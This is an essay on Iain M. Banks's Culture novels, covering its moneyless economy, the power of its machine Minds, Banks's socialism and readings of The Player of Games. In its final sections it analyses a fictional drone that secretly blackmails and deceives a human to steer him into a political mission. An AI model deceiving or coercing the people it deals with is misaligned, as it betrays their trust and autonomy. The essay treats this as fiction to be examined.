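# Money, Planning and Rule by Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture

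## The Culture, its Minds and the books that describe it

The Culture is a fictional interstellar civilisation in ten science fiction books by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks (1954–2013), published between 1987 and 2012. Its citizens are humanoids and intelligent machines. The most powerful machines, the Minds, run the ships and artificial worlds on which nearly everyone lives. The Culture has no money, private property or laws, and nobody has to work. Brett (2023), in *Review of The Culture of “The Culture”*, called it "one of the most attractive social systems in science fiction" and wrote that immensely powerful AIs do "all the behind-the-scenes work of governance". These remarks raise two questions that readers have argued over since the first novel: how an economy without money could work, and who holds power in a society that depends on machines far cleverer than its people.

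### Citizens, ships and worlds

Most of the basic facts come from Banks himself. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes a "group-civilisation" that seven or eight humanoid species formed about nine thousand years ago, when ships and habitats in space united to stay independent of the states and companies they had come from. About thirty trillion people belong to it. The books call them human, but they do not descend from the people of Earth. Banks told Conyers (2011, *In conversation with David Conyers*) that the Culture found Earth in 1977 and is leaving it alone for now, as part of the control group in an experiment on whether interference does any good.

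Culture humans normally live three and a half to four centuries, and for about three hundred of those years they look to be in their mid-twenties. Their ancestors altered the species' genes so that people can switch off pain, release drugs from their own glands at will and change sex over about a year. They die by custom rather than necessity. Some people choose immortality, and others have themselves stored and woken centuries later.

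Machines can be persons too. A drone is a mobile machine with roughly human-level intelligence and the same rights as a human; Banks suggested to Conyers that readers picture "sarcastic suitcases". A Mind is an artificial intelligence far beyond human ability that runs a large ship or habitat, and it is also a person and a citizen. Banks compared a Mind's relation to its ship with that of a brain to a body. The ship therefore has no captain and needs no crew, and he described the status of the humans and drones on board as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Norman's 2017 doctoral thesis, *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, adds that the Minds handle the whole civilisation's day-to-day bureaucracy with a small fraction of their capacity.

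Hardly anyone lives on a planet. Most citizens live on Orbitals, spinning ring-shaped artificial worlds about three million kilometres across that circle a star. The inhabitants walk on the inner surface, where the spin holds them down as gravity would. Banks wanted a single rotation to supply both an Earthlike weight and an Earthlike day, which more or less fixes the size. A ring that turns once in 24 hours produces one Earth gravity at its rim only if it is about 3.7 million kilometres across, not far from his round figure.

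He also worked out how little matter such worlds need. The mass of the Earth would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with twenty times the Earth's surface and room for perhaps 50 billion people, and 600 full Orbitals would hold the entire Culture. The Culture does not dismantle planets, but Banks thought that the comets and asteroids of an average solar system would provide enough matter for at least one Orbital. Citizens therefore have no need to compete for living space.

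The Hub sits at the centre of the ring, usually not joined to it. The name refers to both the station and the controlling intelligence housed there, often a Mind. A Hub runs, or helps to run, the Orbital's transport, manufacturing and maintenance. It also connects calls, answers reference questions and directs arriving and departing ships.

The largest ships are the General Systems Vehicles, or GSVs, which are kilometres long and carry millions of people and machines. Each one holds all the Culture's knowledge and, given raw material, can do anything that can be done elsewhere in the Culture. Banks considered a single GSV at least as capable as a large state, and arguably as capable as a whole planet. The Culture therefore has no capital whose loss would cripple it, and any GSV could in principle restart the civilisation.

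GSVs belong to Contact, the part of the Culture that studies other civilisations and deals with them when it thinks this prudent. Contact has a section for espionage and covert intervention, Special Circumstances, which Wilson compares to a secret service (*In conversation with Andrew J Wilson*). The section's agents include humans, drones and Minds, and sometimes mercenaries from outside who do work that Culture people would find distasteful. Contact is small, and an ordinary citizen will rarely meet one of its ships. Contact and Special Circumstances supply most of the series' plots, but Banks warned that Contact "no more typifies its host than an armed service does a peaceful state".

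### Abundance, planning and power

Critics usually describe the Culture as a post-scarcity society, meaning that it can produce material goods so easily that nobody has to go without them or work for them. This is different from a planned economy, in which production follows deliberately chosen goals rather than prices and profit. The Soviet Union had a planned economy but not abundance, and a post-scarcity society could, at least in theory, do little planning.

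In his 1994 essay, Banks defended planned economies against markets, but he placed the Culture beyond even planning, with an economy "hardly worthy of a separate definition". He said more bluntly in an interview with Roberts (2014), a scholar of the series, that the Culture has no private property, no money and no need to take a job in order to eat.

Abundance means there is enough for everyone, but it does not determine what to build next, where to build it, or who should decide. A civilisation with the matter and energy for another Orbital can build it or leave the asteroids where they are, and someone must still choose even without prices and budgets. The question about money therefore leads to the question about power, since the Minds operate most of the equipment needed to carry out any decision.

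Writers use different verbs for what the Minds do. SF Encyclopedia's *Banks, Iain M* says that they govern the ships and habitats, but also denies that the Culture has any "Secret Masters". Banks preferred to write that a Hub runs an Orbital's systems, and he left public decisions to votes among the citizens. Running a transport system does not obviously amount to ruling its passengers, but it may come close when the same intelligence also runs the factories, the library and the air supply.

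### The books

Roberts counts "eight (or nine) novels, a novella and one (or two) short stories" in the Culture series. Much of the uncertainty comes from *Inversions*, which generally appears without the label "A Culture novel" and never openly says that its two visitors come from the Culture. Norman treats it as an integral part of the series, which gives the usual total of ten books (nine novels and one collection).

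| Year | Work | What it adds on money, planning and power |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | *Consider Phlebas* | The Culture at war with the religious Idirans, through the eyes of a mercenary who hates it; an appendix gives the Culture's reasons for fighting |
| 1988 | *The Player of Games* | A Culture citizen competes in an empire that has money, rank and private property |
| 1989 | *The State of the Art* | A Contact crew compares the Culture with the Earth of 1977 (a novella; the collection of the same name followed in 1991) |
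| 1990 | *Use of Weapons* | A mercenary does violent work for Special Circumstances, and the guilt for it falls partly on his employers |
| 1994 | "A Few Notes on the Culture" | Banks's own account of the Culture's origins, economy, customs and votes |
| 1996 | *Excession* | Minds take the leading parts and disagree, sometimes secretly, about what to do |
| 1998 | *Inversions* | Two people from the Culture hold opposite views on interfering with a backward planet |
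| 2000 | *Look to Windward* | Life on one Orbital under its Hub Mind, in the aftermath of an intervention that led to a civil war |
| 2008 | *Matter* | Weak civilisations live in the shadow of stronger ones, and an agent born outside the Culture looks at it sceptically |
| 2010 | *Surface Detail* | A ruthless magnate from a society with money, and a war over virtual hells |
| 2012 | *The Hydrogen Sonata* | A civilisation prepares to Sublime, that is, to leave the material universe for another form of existence, which the Culture has so far declined to do |

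Banks published *Consider Phlebas* first, though he had already drafted *Use of Weapons* and *The Player of Games* when he wrote it, so readers first met his utopia through a man who wanted it to lose. The books do not build towards a complete description of the Culture. Hachette's *Iain M Banks talks to The View From Here* (2010) records that when asked whether he had a grand plan for it, Banks replied that "having no plan is the plan". He wrote each novel about whatever interested him at the time. *Excession*, for instance, has the fullest account of the Minds, which he compared in The Irish Times' *Culture vulture* to Greek gods, "fallible and contentious and always squabbling".

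On 10 August 1994 Ken MacLeod, a science-fiction writer and a friend of Banks since their schooldays, posted Banks's essay *A few notes on The Culture* to the Usenet group rec.arts.sf.written at Banks's request. Usenet was a network of online discussion forums that flourished before most people used the web. Banks kept the copyright for commercial purposes but encouraged everyone else to copy the text freely. Some copies acquired additions, such as the headings "Economics" and "Legal system" in one web version, which are not in the original post. A printed version followed in the 2004 American edition of *The State of the Art*.

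### Why the evidence comes in fragments

Banks seldom set a plot among the Culture's ordinary citizens. He told the science-fiction website io9 in 2008 that the vast majority of the Culture's business is "boringly peaceful", and that books that only praised it would produce nothing but yawns. So he sent his characters to the Culture's edges, where it meets societies that do not share its values, and gave much of the story to sceptics and enemies. SF Encyclopedia similarly argues that the Culture works well as an argument, but that lives inside it "are not easily made storyable".

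It is hard to learn from the novels how the Culture works. None of them follows a request for a house until the house is built, or a local vote from proposal to result. A reader has to piece together asides, conversations on board ship, the opening chapters of *The Player of Games* before its hero leaves home, and the remarks of foreigners who may be wrong. *Look to Windward*, set mostly on an Orbital, is the main exception, though several of its important witnesses are also outsiders.

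That is why the essay is so important. It describes the Culture's population, history, institutions and customs in one place, in Banks's own voice, and gives figures that the novels mostly omit. But it has limits as evidence. Banks wrote it when only four of the ten books had appeared, so it does not cover the conspiracies in *Excession* or Masaq', the Orbital in *Look to Windward*. He opened it by reminding readers that the Culture "doesn't really exist", and years later he told Conyers that it was "more of a symbol, not a blueprint". He could also misremember his own inventions. In the same conversation he said Orbitals were ten million kilometres across, which is the essay's figure for their circumference.

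Banks's own statements, the events of the novels and the claims of his characters are different kinds of evidence, and they can conflict. In *Consider Phlebas*, the protagonist, Horza, detests the Culture and its machines, but he is an enemy in wartime and his opinion proves little beyond his own hostility. By Norman's count, Balveda, a Culture agent, effectively saves Horza's life at least twice. This is evidence of how one agent behaves towards an enemy, but not of who makes the decisions back home. Banks told Roberts that he had bent over backwards in that novel to present the opposing view, and then revealed his own allegiance by saying "La Culture: c'est moi".

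Sometimes the different kinds of evidence agree. Fal 'Ngeestra, a Culture citizen in the same novel, reflects that her civilisation has no clear boundary and "just fades away at the edges", and Banks repeated the thought as his own in the essay. It can also be hard to tell from the tone who is speaking. The line about passengers, pets and parasites sounds like an enemy's taunt, but Banks wrote it in his own voice in 1994 and said it again to Conyers in 2011.

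Readers disagree about how far an author's word should bind them. In *cultural critique commencing*, Raven announced a re-reading of all Banks's science fiction, which began in November 2026 and treats the Culture as "effectively independent of its creator". On this approach, Banks's politics may explain why he invented the Culture but cannot settle what sort of society the novels portray. That seems right, particularly for the question of power. Banks's statement that nobody in the Culture is exploited shows what he intended. Whether its humans and drones govern themselves, or live well under Minds that govern them, also depends on what the Minds do in the novels when the humans and drones want something different.

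## Banks's socialism and his quarrel with American space opera, 1970s to 1987

### An employer for Zakalwe

Banks invented the Culture to solve a plotting problem. In the early 1970s, as a student at Stirling University, he wanted to write about Zakalwe, a gifted and badly damaged mercenary who would fight on the right side, so he needed an employer for the character. In interviews conducted in 2010, Banks told Roberts (2014) that he devised the Culture as "a single-use solution", a good society that would still hire a killer for its dirty work. The novel, *Use of Weapons*, was not published until 1990.

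Banks dated the first draft to 1974, when he was 20, in Publishers Weekly's *The Broadest of Canvases* (2012). Paul Kincaid, who wrote a study of Banks's fiction, dates it to 1973 in Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview about Iain Banks 2* (2024). Brett dates a poem called "Zakalwe's Song" to 1973, so Banks may have invented the soldier slightly before he drafted the book. On any of these dates, Banks had written about the Culture more than four years before Margaret Thatcher became prime minister.

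Banks decided that the Culture was good before he devised its institutions. In another interview that Norman quotes, he said he wanted Zakalwe to work for "unarguably good guys", "so that the emphasis would be on his morality, not theirs". He then had to find a society that fit this premise. His friend Ken MacLeod told Liptak, in *Interview with Ken MacLeod about Iain M. Banks*, that Banks did so by working out what kind of society he would most like to live in himself. From the beginning, Banks also required that the Culture be able to prove with statistics, rather than merely assert, that its meddling in other societies generally did good.

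Publishers turned the early drafts down. According to Kincaid's chronology, Banks wrote *The State of the Art* in 1977 while staying with MacLeod in London. He got the idea for *The Player of Games* in 1978 from a burning strip of grass he saw while driving from Washington to Los Angeles. When that novel narrowly failed to sell, he tried something other than science fiction and wrote *The Wasp Factory*, about a murderous teenager on a Scottish island, which made his name in 1984. He drafted *Consider Phlebas* while publishers were still considering the manuscript of *The Wasp Factory*. He had been writing about the Culture for more than a decade before readers first heard of it.

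### The moral high ground of space opera

Banks also objected to some of the science fiction he loved. As a boy he read through the science fiction in Gourock library by looking for the publisher Gollancz's yellow covers, and he realised only years later how much of it was by Robert Heinlein, the American author of *Starship Troopers*. He told Roberts that by the 1970s he found British science fiction "a bit miserablist" and the American kind "too right wing". He wanted the thoughtfulness and sense of proportion of British science fiction with the energy and optimism of American science fiction.

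His particular target was space opera, the branch of the genre that deals in starships, galactic wars and larger-than-life heroes. MacLeod told Liptak that Banks disliked how its writers projected their own society unchanged into the far future, and so quietly endorsed its capitalism, militarism and imperialism. Isaac Asimov's more liberal futures annoyed him too, because they reproduced suburbia in space. He admired Frank Herbert's *Dune* but thought it absurd that people who could cross interstellar space should live under feudalism. Ursula Le Guin had made much the same complaint in a 1975 essay that Norman quotes, saying that nobody in American science fiction considered socialism and that competitive capitalism was presented as the destiny of the whole galaxy.

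Banks and MacLeod had learned some of this from *New Worlds Quarterly*, a British paperback series whose critics, M. John Harrison and John Clute, attacked the genre's conservatism. Harrison called space opera "clammy witlessness". He also wrote a space opera, *The Centauri Device* (1974), which Banks acknowledged as an influence. Banks often joked that he meant to capture the moral high ground of space opera for the Left. He intended to keep the battles and enormous machines but change the society they belonged to. As one result, Culture ships have no captains. Banks told Roberts that a Culture ship was not there for someone to command "in the Star Trek manner".

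"Too right wing" is too sweeping a description of American science fiction, and MacLeod, summarising his friend's view, allowed that it generalised unfairly. Le Guin, an American, published *The Dispossessed*, about an anarchist society without money, in 1974, the year in which Banks said he drafted *Use of Weapons*. Norman thinks that her work clearly inspired the Culture. Banks was less sure. He told Roberts that, of the women writers he admired, only Le Guin could have influenced him, and that he did not know that she had. A left-wing alternative already existed in America, though Banks could fairly claim that few people had tried to write one with hyper-weapons and ships kilometres long.

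### Politics and a pocket calculator

Banks called himself a socialist and voted Labour for decades. According to MacLeod, whom Norman cites, he became disillusioned with Tony Blair's party and so gave his practical vote to the Scottish National Party and his protest vote to the Scottish Socialists. He opposed every war Britain fought in his lifetime except Kosovo, and he cut up his passport and posted it to Downing Street in protest at the invasion of Iraq. He described the politics of the Culture novels to Roberts as "generally socialist or communitarian".

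Banks was less interested in theory. He thought Marx was too keen to present his subject as a science, but found him a useful guide to how people's economic position shapes their lives. Kincaid says Banks seldom named political thinkers and that his friend MacLeod was further to the left. When MacLeod first heard Banks describe the Culture, he replied that it was communism in Marx's sense, a society of abundance with no classes, state or money. Banks came to agree, but MacLeod doubts the label affected the books, since Banks "just worked it all out from first principles".

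That testimony counts against Arnott's description of the Culture, in *Iain Banks & The Culture*, as "an utterly bolshevik creation". Arnott, a Scottish socialist, opens his essay with a passage from *The State of the Art* in which a Contact agent wants maximum interference on Earth, on a programme that would have pleased Trotsky. But only the character wants this, and Contact leaves Earth alone in the novella. Banks himself, in a 2010 interview reprinted in GamesRadar+'s *From The Archives*, described the Culture's moral outlook as "very wishy-washy liberalism", except with hyper-weapons. He refused to accept that anyone ever has to do bad things to achieve good ones, and gave the example of the Soviet labour camps, where many of the people in charge had at first believed they were building a better society.

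By that standard the Culture should never have hired Zakalwe, and Banks knew it. He said he would have liked the Culture to live up to the principle, but that Special Circumstances sometimes decides otherwise, and that those lapses were much of what interested him in the novels.

He also separated the politics of utopia from its technology. He told Roberts that a "practical utopia" is any society run for the general benefit of all, with as little suffering and as much well-being as its means allow, so a band of hunter-gatherers could qualify. An "idealistic utopia" needs post-scarcity and can do more or less as it pleases. On this account, a poor society does not have to wait for abundance before it can be run for everyone's benefit. But Banks doubted that human beings could manage even the practical kind without changing their genes, because he thought them too tribal and selfish.

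In the 1970s MacLeod asked Banks how anyone would get to the Culture. As Banks described it, the Culture did not seem to have come from class struggle or revolution, and neither man believed that benevolent rulers would hand such a society down. *Ken Macloed on Iain Banks*, a World Socialist forum thread, reproduces MacLeod's 2013 recollection of the answer. Banks pointed to his pocket calculator. On his last holiday job, on a construction site, one of the workers had borrowed it to check a stack of wage slips and found that he and his mates were being underpaid. They took the figures to the management, which paid up.

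Banks concluded from this that classes would still have conflicting interests, but that cheap information and computing power would let the majority prove their claims as well as enforce them. He thought people would then see what automation and abundance made possible, and resistance would come to seem irrational and weaken. When Roberts asked him about the episode in 2010, he agreed "up to a point" that it had taught him to see technology as empowering. He said it had happened at the Inverkip power station, where he had worked for a few months as the pipework firm's pay and bonus clerk.

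Nick Hubble, a critic whom Norman quotes, goes further and says that Banks came up with the idea of the Culture on that site, which is slightly wrong. In MacLeod's account, Banks had already described the Culture and was explaining how it might have come about. Banks himself said he invented it for Zakalwe.

A contributor to the forum thread, rodshaw, found the weak point in the argument. The workers won money that the law already entitled them to. The calculator helped them enforce a contract, but it did not change who owned the site or set the wages. Knowledge might still help with that, but Banks's example does not show how. The breakaway of ships and habitats in his later essay also differs from this example. Norman suggests that the break was probably a workers' uprising or some other revolution, but concedes that nobody will ever know for certain. MacLeod's recollection makes an uprising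 less likely, at least as the young Banks imagined the break.

### Did Thatcher provoke the Culture?

Because the first Culture novel appeared in 1987, near the height of Thatcher's power, critics have often read the series as a reply to her. Roberts asked Banks how much the 1979 election had affected his ideas about utopia. "Almost no impact, at least immediately," Banks answered. He was imagining a civilisation that had arisen from a dozen others, each made up of hundreds of "statistically irrelevant states", and the election was minor by comparison.

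The dates support Banks's account. Before Thatcher took office, he had drafted *Use of Weapons* and *The State of the Art* and had seen the fire that inspired *The Player of Games*.

Yet in the same set of interviews he said that he "really" did blame her. In his view, she had done everything she could to turn selfishness from a vice into a virtue, and the most selfish people had then wrecked the world economy in the financial crisis of 2008 and kept their bonuses. He called the creed "Greedism" and "Marketolatry", the worship of markets. The two answers fit together well enough, since the first is about where the Culture came from and the second is about what Banks had come to hate by 2010.

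MacLeod told Liptak that after *Consider Phlebas* Banks revised three space operas that publishers had rejected, among them *The Player of Games* (1988) and *Use of Weapons* (1990). Banks may therefore have written a jibe at greed in either book before or after the 1979 election. He could not have got the idea for the Culture from Thatcherism, but it could easily have sharpened what he wrote about the Culture's opponents.

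Norman's 2021 book makes most sense when read in this way. Its publisher says the book presents the Culture as a socialist alternative form of globalisation and a critique of the "neo-liberal present", meaning the market-led politics that has prevailed since the 1980s. Brett reports that Norman relates the series to the Cold War and Thatcherism, as events that inspired Banks's thinking. This account is persuasive for a series that ran until 2012, but it explains the first draft much less well.

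The Culture does without wages, money and a powerful state, all of which post-war Britain kept, so it is hard to read as a continuation of the social democracy that Thatcher set about dismantling. Parts of Banks's life do suit that reading, since he worked after university for British Steel, which the state then owned, and was a loyal Labour voter. But in 1974 Labour had just returned to office and the dismantling had not begun. If the novels defend public provision against the market, they took on that role later, as Britain changed.

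### The libertarian claim

Some of Banks's keenest readers were libertarians, the political camp he liked least. Libertarians, in the usual American sense, believe that people should be free to live as they choose under a minimal state or none, and they generally treat private property as the foundation of that freedom. In 2009 the Libertarian Futurist Society made *Matter* a finalist for its Prometheus Award. *The Endless Lives of Iain M. Banks*, a libertarian tribute written after his death in 2013, called the series a "left-libertarian thought experiment" about an anarchist society with no government, laws or money.

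*The Endless Lives of Iain M. Banks* bases its case on consent. People in the Culture may do as they like with their bodies and lives, provided they do not coerce anyone. The essay's best example comes from *Surface Detail*, where a curious human agrees to let a Mind occupy his body for a year and the Mind abuses it for fun. Other Minds think the arrangement is in poor taste but allow it because the man agreed.

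In Banks's 2009 novel *Transition*, the character whom the tribute calls the story's voice of wisdom dismisses libertarianism as "a simple-minded right wing ideology", and the tribute rightly says it is safe to say that Banks agreed. When Roberts told him in 2010 that critics had claimed the Culture for American libertarianism, Banks said he had had no idea and that he pretty much despised the doctrine. He asked whether these people had looked at the world's problems and concluded that it needed a bit more selfishness. He allowed that libertarianism might be a progressive force in the right circumstances, and that he would agree with parts of it, but asked which bit of "not having private property, and the absence of money" they had missed.

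That reply is decisive against anyone who grounds freedom in ownership. It is weaker against the 2013 essay, which noticed that the Culture has no money and listed this among its attractions. Kincaid, who is not a libertarian, told the Science Fiction Book Club that the Culture is "ripe for complete individualism" because nobody lacks anything, and people who already have as much as their neighbours cannot enrich themselves at their neighbours' expense. Abundance lets the Culture combine the personal liberty that libertarians want with the equality that socialists want, and avoid most of the arguments the two sides have on Earth.

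"No government" is the weaker part of the libertarian description. The essay says only that Minds work with humans on large social problems, mostly through groups formed for the purpose. Someone who distrusts concentrated power might be expected to examine the Minds more closely, since they run every habitat, and the first character to do so in print was an enemy of the Culture.

### Through Horza's eyes

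Kincaid invited Banks to his first science-fiction convention in 1986, which prompted him to return to the unfinished *Consider Phlebas*. Banks persuaded Macmillan, which had never published science fiction, to take the book, and it came out in April 1987. Norman believes that Banks deliberately chose to begin with it, since *The Player of Games*, whose hero is a Culture citizen, would have been a much easier introduction. In Kincaid's account, chance may have played a larger part.

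According to an early passage, the Culture would no more adopt an emblem than it would "imprison itself with laws, impoverish itself with money or misguide itself with leaders". The words "communist utopia" appear about twenty pages later, in a story told mostly from the viewpoint of Bora Horza Gobuchul, a Changer, or humanoid who can alter his body to impersonate other people. Horza works for the Idirans, although he does not believe in their god and dislikes their wars of expansion. He prefers them because they are living creatures, whereas the Culture seems to him to belong to its machines. He considers its humans spiritually empty and an evolutionary dead end.

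Horza's complaint about the Culture has little to do with money. Banks had built the Culture to answer capitalists and militarists, but he opened the series with a critic who asks who is in charge. A socialist and a libertarian might both enjoy a society without bosses or police and still have no answer to that question.

Even so, things go badly for Horza. He has to kill a man to earn a place on a pirate ship. When he reaches Schar's World, where the Idirans have sent him to capture a stranded Mind, he finds that Idiran soldiers have murdered the other Changers living there, and the soldiers treat him as an enemy too. One of the soldiers escapes from his custody, and in the violence that follows the last of his companions die and he is fatally wounded. Balveda, the Culture agent he has been holding prisoner, kills the Idiran and brings Horza to the surface. These events give Horza good reason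 to think he has been on the wrong side, and Arnott reads them as slowly undermining his prejudice until he realises this.

Early reviewers were unsure what Banks was doing. Clute, in *Interzone*, saw an orthodox space opera turn into "a subversion of all that's holy to the form", while Colin Greenland, in *Foundation*, was disappointed that the book conformed to the genre throughout. The book supports both readings. It has the chases, gunfights and doomed worlds of the tradition Banks grew up on, but its hero fails and dies, having fought for the wrong side. The Mind he was sent to capture returns to the Culture, becomes a starship and takes his name, Bora Horza Gobuchul.

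## The Empire of Azad as the Culture's opposite in The Player of Games, 1988

*Consider Phlebas* shows the Culture from an enemy's point of view. In his second Culture novel, Banks instead sends a Culture citizen to observe another society. Jernau Morat Gurgeh, the Culture's most famous player of board games, grew up without money, laws or rulers. The Empire of Azad, in the Small Magellanic Cloud, has all three, and Banks shows how they support one another.

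### A game that hands out offices

The Empire shares its name with a game. In the local language "azad" means a machine or system, and people also use the word for animals and plants. The game took several thousand years to develop and reached its present form about eight hundred years before the story. Roughly every six years, some 12,000 players enter the main tournament. They first use cards and dice to build up their forces, then move to three boards: the Board of Origin, the Board of Form and the Board of Becoming. Each board is at least twenty metres to a side, and players walk on it to reach their pieces. Some pieces are living things that change depending on how a player handles them, and Gurgeh gets to know them by holding them while he sleeps.

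The overall winner becomes emperor. The other players take posts that match their results, as Gualeni explains in *Fictional Games and Utopia* (2021). The tournament also settles policy, because Azadians regard the game as so complete a model of life that a player's convictions show in his moves. The results decide which faction of the ruling class prevails, which religious creeds the empire recognises and "which branch of economic theory will be followed".

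Azadians have three sexes. The apices, an intermediate sex, hold power, while males serve as soldiers and retainers and females are treated as possessions. A passage spoken from the Culture's side, reproduced in Goodreads' *The Player of Games Quotes*, describes this order as a system of ownership. The speaker grants that the Azadians are proud of having abolished slavery, but says a person there "may be partially owned by another" if he has to sell his labour to someone with the means to buy it. In this account, soldiers give themselves most completely because they face death if they disobey, and females usually sell their bodies through a marriage contract with an apex.

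### Gurgeh's journey

At home Gurgeh is bored, because he risks nothing when he plays there. He is also vain, and values being one of the best because "nobody else can have" it. When a gifted young woman plays him in public, he sees a chance of a perfect win that nobody in the Culture has ever achieved. Mawhrin-Skel, a drone supposedly expelled from Special Circumstances for its unstable personality, offers to help him cheat. He agrees, but misses the perfect win anyway. The drone has recorded everything, and threatens to expose him unless he accepts a mission that Special Circumstances has been offering him and gets the drone reinstated.

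The voyage takes two years, and the ship teaches Gurgeh the game on the way. He keeps winning in Azad, even when his opponents work together against him, as the rules allow. When that fails, Azadian officials try bribery, blackmail, slander and murder.

Before a decisive match against a judge, in which the loser will be castrated without anaesthetic, Gurgeh sees the cruelty that the Empire's rulers hide. He walks through the capital at night and finds casual violence in the streets. His companion drone, Flere-Imsaho, then shows him the restricted television channels, on which people torture and kill for entertainment. Viewers of higher rank may watch more of this. The drone tells Gurgeh that the cruelty also "boils down to ownership", to taking and having. Gurgeh then beats the judge without further qualms. Horová (2022), in *The State at Play*, points out that the drone's revelations were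 part of the Culture's plan to keep him playing.

Gurgeh plays the final against the emperor, Nicosar, on a planet where a natural fire periodically sweeps the land. The fire was presumably inspired by the burning grass that Banks saw from his car in 1978. By the final, Gurgeh has spoken the Azadian language for so long that the drone notices a new callousness in his play. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, a 2009 essay by Alan Jacobs, connects his recovery to his return to Marain, the language that Minds designed for the Culture. After speaking it again, he realises that he has been playing as the Culture, with authority spread widely over the board and no hierarchy among his forces. Nicosar plays as the Empire, so the match sets the two political systems against each other.

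Gurgeh wins, and the emperor, Nicosar, is disgusted. He thinks the game exists for people to fight and struggle against, and that Gurgeh has treated it "like some filthy dance". Nicosar also demands to know why anything should be fair when life is not. Gurgeh concedes that life is not fair "intrinsically", but answers that people can choose to try to make it so, as the Culture has. He does not claim that equality is natural, and he has noticed that the Azadians talk of "human nature" whenever they have something inhuman to justify.

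Nicosar then has the hall set alight, orders his guards to kill everyone in it and attacks Gurgeh. Nicosar dies when the drone deflects a shot from his own weapon. Gurgeh asks the ship what the Culture did about the Empire afterwards, and learns that it did nothing, because the place "fell apart all on its own".

### "How can you own a planet?"

During his stay Gurgeh talks with Hamin, a high official who is curious about what the Culture forbids and what its citizens can have. *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism* (Damnjanović, 2023) quotes their exchange about property, in which Hamin asks what would happen if he wanted something unreasonable, such as his own planet. Gurgeh shakes his head and asks how anyone can own a planet. When Hamin persists, Gurgeh supposes that a person could land on an unoccupied one without annoying anybody, then asks, "But how would you stop other people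 landing there too?"

Hamin asks whether he could buy a fleet of warships. Gurgeh tells him that all the Culture's ships are sentient, and that Hamin could try telling one what to do but would not get very far.

Written out in full, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Owning a planet means more than living on it, because an owner can keep other people off.
2. Somebody has to keep them off, either a public authority or the owner's private forces.
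3. The Culture has no public authority that would enforce such a claim.
4. Private forces able to guard a planet would need warships.
5. The Culture's warships are persons, so nobody can buy them and they are free to refuse.
6. So nobody in the Culture can own a planet, though anybody may live on one.

Hamin has probably never had to think about the second step, since courts and soldiers take care of it for him at home. The argument depends most on the fifth step. If the ships were mere machines, or had crews who needed wages, the first person to gain control of a fleet could restore property by himself, and abundance would not stop him. Damnjanović attributes the absence of property in the Culture to abundance, arguing that ownership loses its appeal once anything can be copied without effort. This explains clothes and furniture well, but nobody in the conversation suggests copying a planet,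 and Gurgeh's answer does not mention abundance.

Hamin laughs that the ships only *think* they are sentient, and Gurgeh replies that some of the Culture's human citizens share the delusion. Hamin's purchase makes sense only if the ships are things. Damnjanović compares the exchange with Marx's prediction that private ownership of the globe would one day look as absurd as one man's ownership of another. Gurgeh finds both kinds of ownership absurd, and thinks nobody can own the planet because nobody can own the ships.

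This argument shows that no human could take a planet by commanding Culture ships against their will, but it does not show what would stop the ships if they wanted a planet for themselves. Hamin cannot easily raise this objection because he does not believe that the machines can want anything.

### Does the best player win?

In theory anyone may enter the tournament, but the rulers control who can acquire the skill it tests. Horová notes that good schooling and training in the game go to the privileged, so the same kinds of people reach the upper rounds each time. According to Gualeni, the rulers also hold down the intelligence of everyone else through selective birth control and sterilisation, the starvation of particular areas, and mass deportation.

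Yet the game is a real contest. A foreigner with two years of study beats people who have trained all their lives, which could hardly happen if officials fixed every result. The rulers honour the results as long as the right people win, and otherwise they falsify the news. As Gurgeh nears the final, they have him give an interview in which he says he is withdrawing and expresses awe at the game and the Empire, and they broadcast faked matches to the public.

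The ship tells Gurgeh that the game and Azadian life demand the same qualities "to ensure dominance". So even if the Empire gave every child the same training and reported every match honestly, the tournament would still make whoever was best at dominating others emperor. Fairer selection would change who ruled but leave the hierarchy as steep as before. This is a better argument against Azad than the corruption, because a reformer could not answer it by making the competition fair.

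Gualeni is more hopeful about the game. He thinks any order based on it can be overthrown from within, because the game includes chance and its rules cannot dictate how people will play. The Empire's history gives this view little support. The game had existed in its present form for about eight centuries, and the player who broke the system came from outside, backed by a powerful civilisation.

### Why the Empire fell

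Joseph Heath, in *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), treats Azad as a thought experiment about how customs hold societies together. He argues that a society's culture usually fits its institutions. People under constant military threat celebrate martial virtues, and industrial societies with strict working hours prize punctuality. Azad takes this fit to an extreme. The Empire is "literally held together by a cultural practice", and it collapses when the emperor loses to an outsider. Heath sees the Culture as the reverse case, because machines have taken over the jobs that customs once helped people to do, and its games don't hold the society together. This difference explains much of the final, in which Gurgeh is as absorbed in the game as Nicosar but can go home if he loses.

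One remark in the novel directly supports Heath: the system assumes that the game and life are the same thing, and "just by believing that, they make it so."

The ending is a poor test of Heath's reading, however, because too much happens at once. The Azadian public never saw Gurgeh's last victories, and that night the Empire lost its emperor and many of its most powerful people when unrest was already growing. Nicosar faced more than defeat in a game, because the drone had told him on the eve of the final that Gurgeh was playing for the Culture in earnest, and that the Culture would take over the Empire by force if Nicosar lost. A state might well collapse after all that, whatever its people believed about a board game. Heath's account fits Nicosar's despair better than it fits the fall of the Empire.

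Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that Gurgeh's victory shows that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy" even in a game that ruthless competitors designed. He does not mention the blackmail or the threat of invasion, which complicate that reading.

Even in the game itself, Gurgeh had advantages besides good values. The Culture chose him from a population of trillions, his drug glands sharpened his play, and a ship tutored him privately. At one point he wonders whether to argue that "conscious cooperation was more efficient than feral competition". The novel certainly leans that way, but the match can only illustrate the claim, because Banks decided who would win.

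### The passed pawn

On the last page the narrator reveals that it is Flere-Imsaho, the drone that went with Gurgeh to Azad, and also Mawhrin-Skel, the drone that blackmailed him. Its role as a disgraced outcast was a disguise, and it used the cheating and the recording to recruit him. Gurgeh finds out that the Culture used him to bring down the Empire, but he never learns who trapped him. Banks called the final chapter "The Passed Pawn", a chess term for a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop.

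So the contrast between the two societies cannot be that one coerces people and the other does not. Both sides tried to blackmail Gurgeh, and only the Culture succeeded. It could not dock his wages or threaten him with prison. It found the one thing that a man with no material needs was still afraid to lose, his reputation, and that was enough. (Whether this makes the Minds his rulers at home is a larger dispute.)

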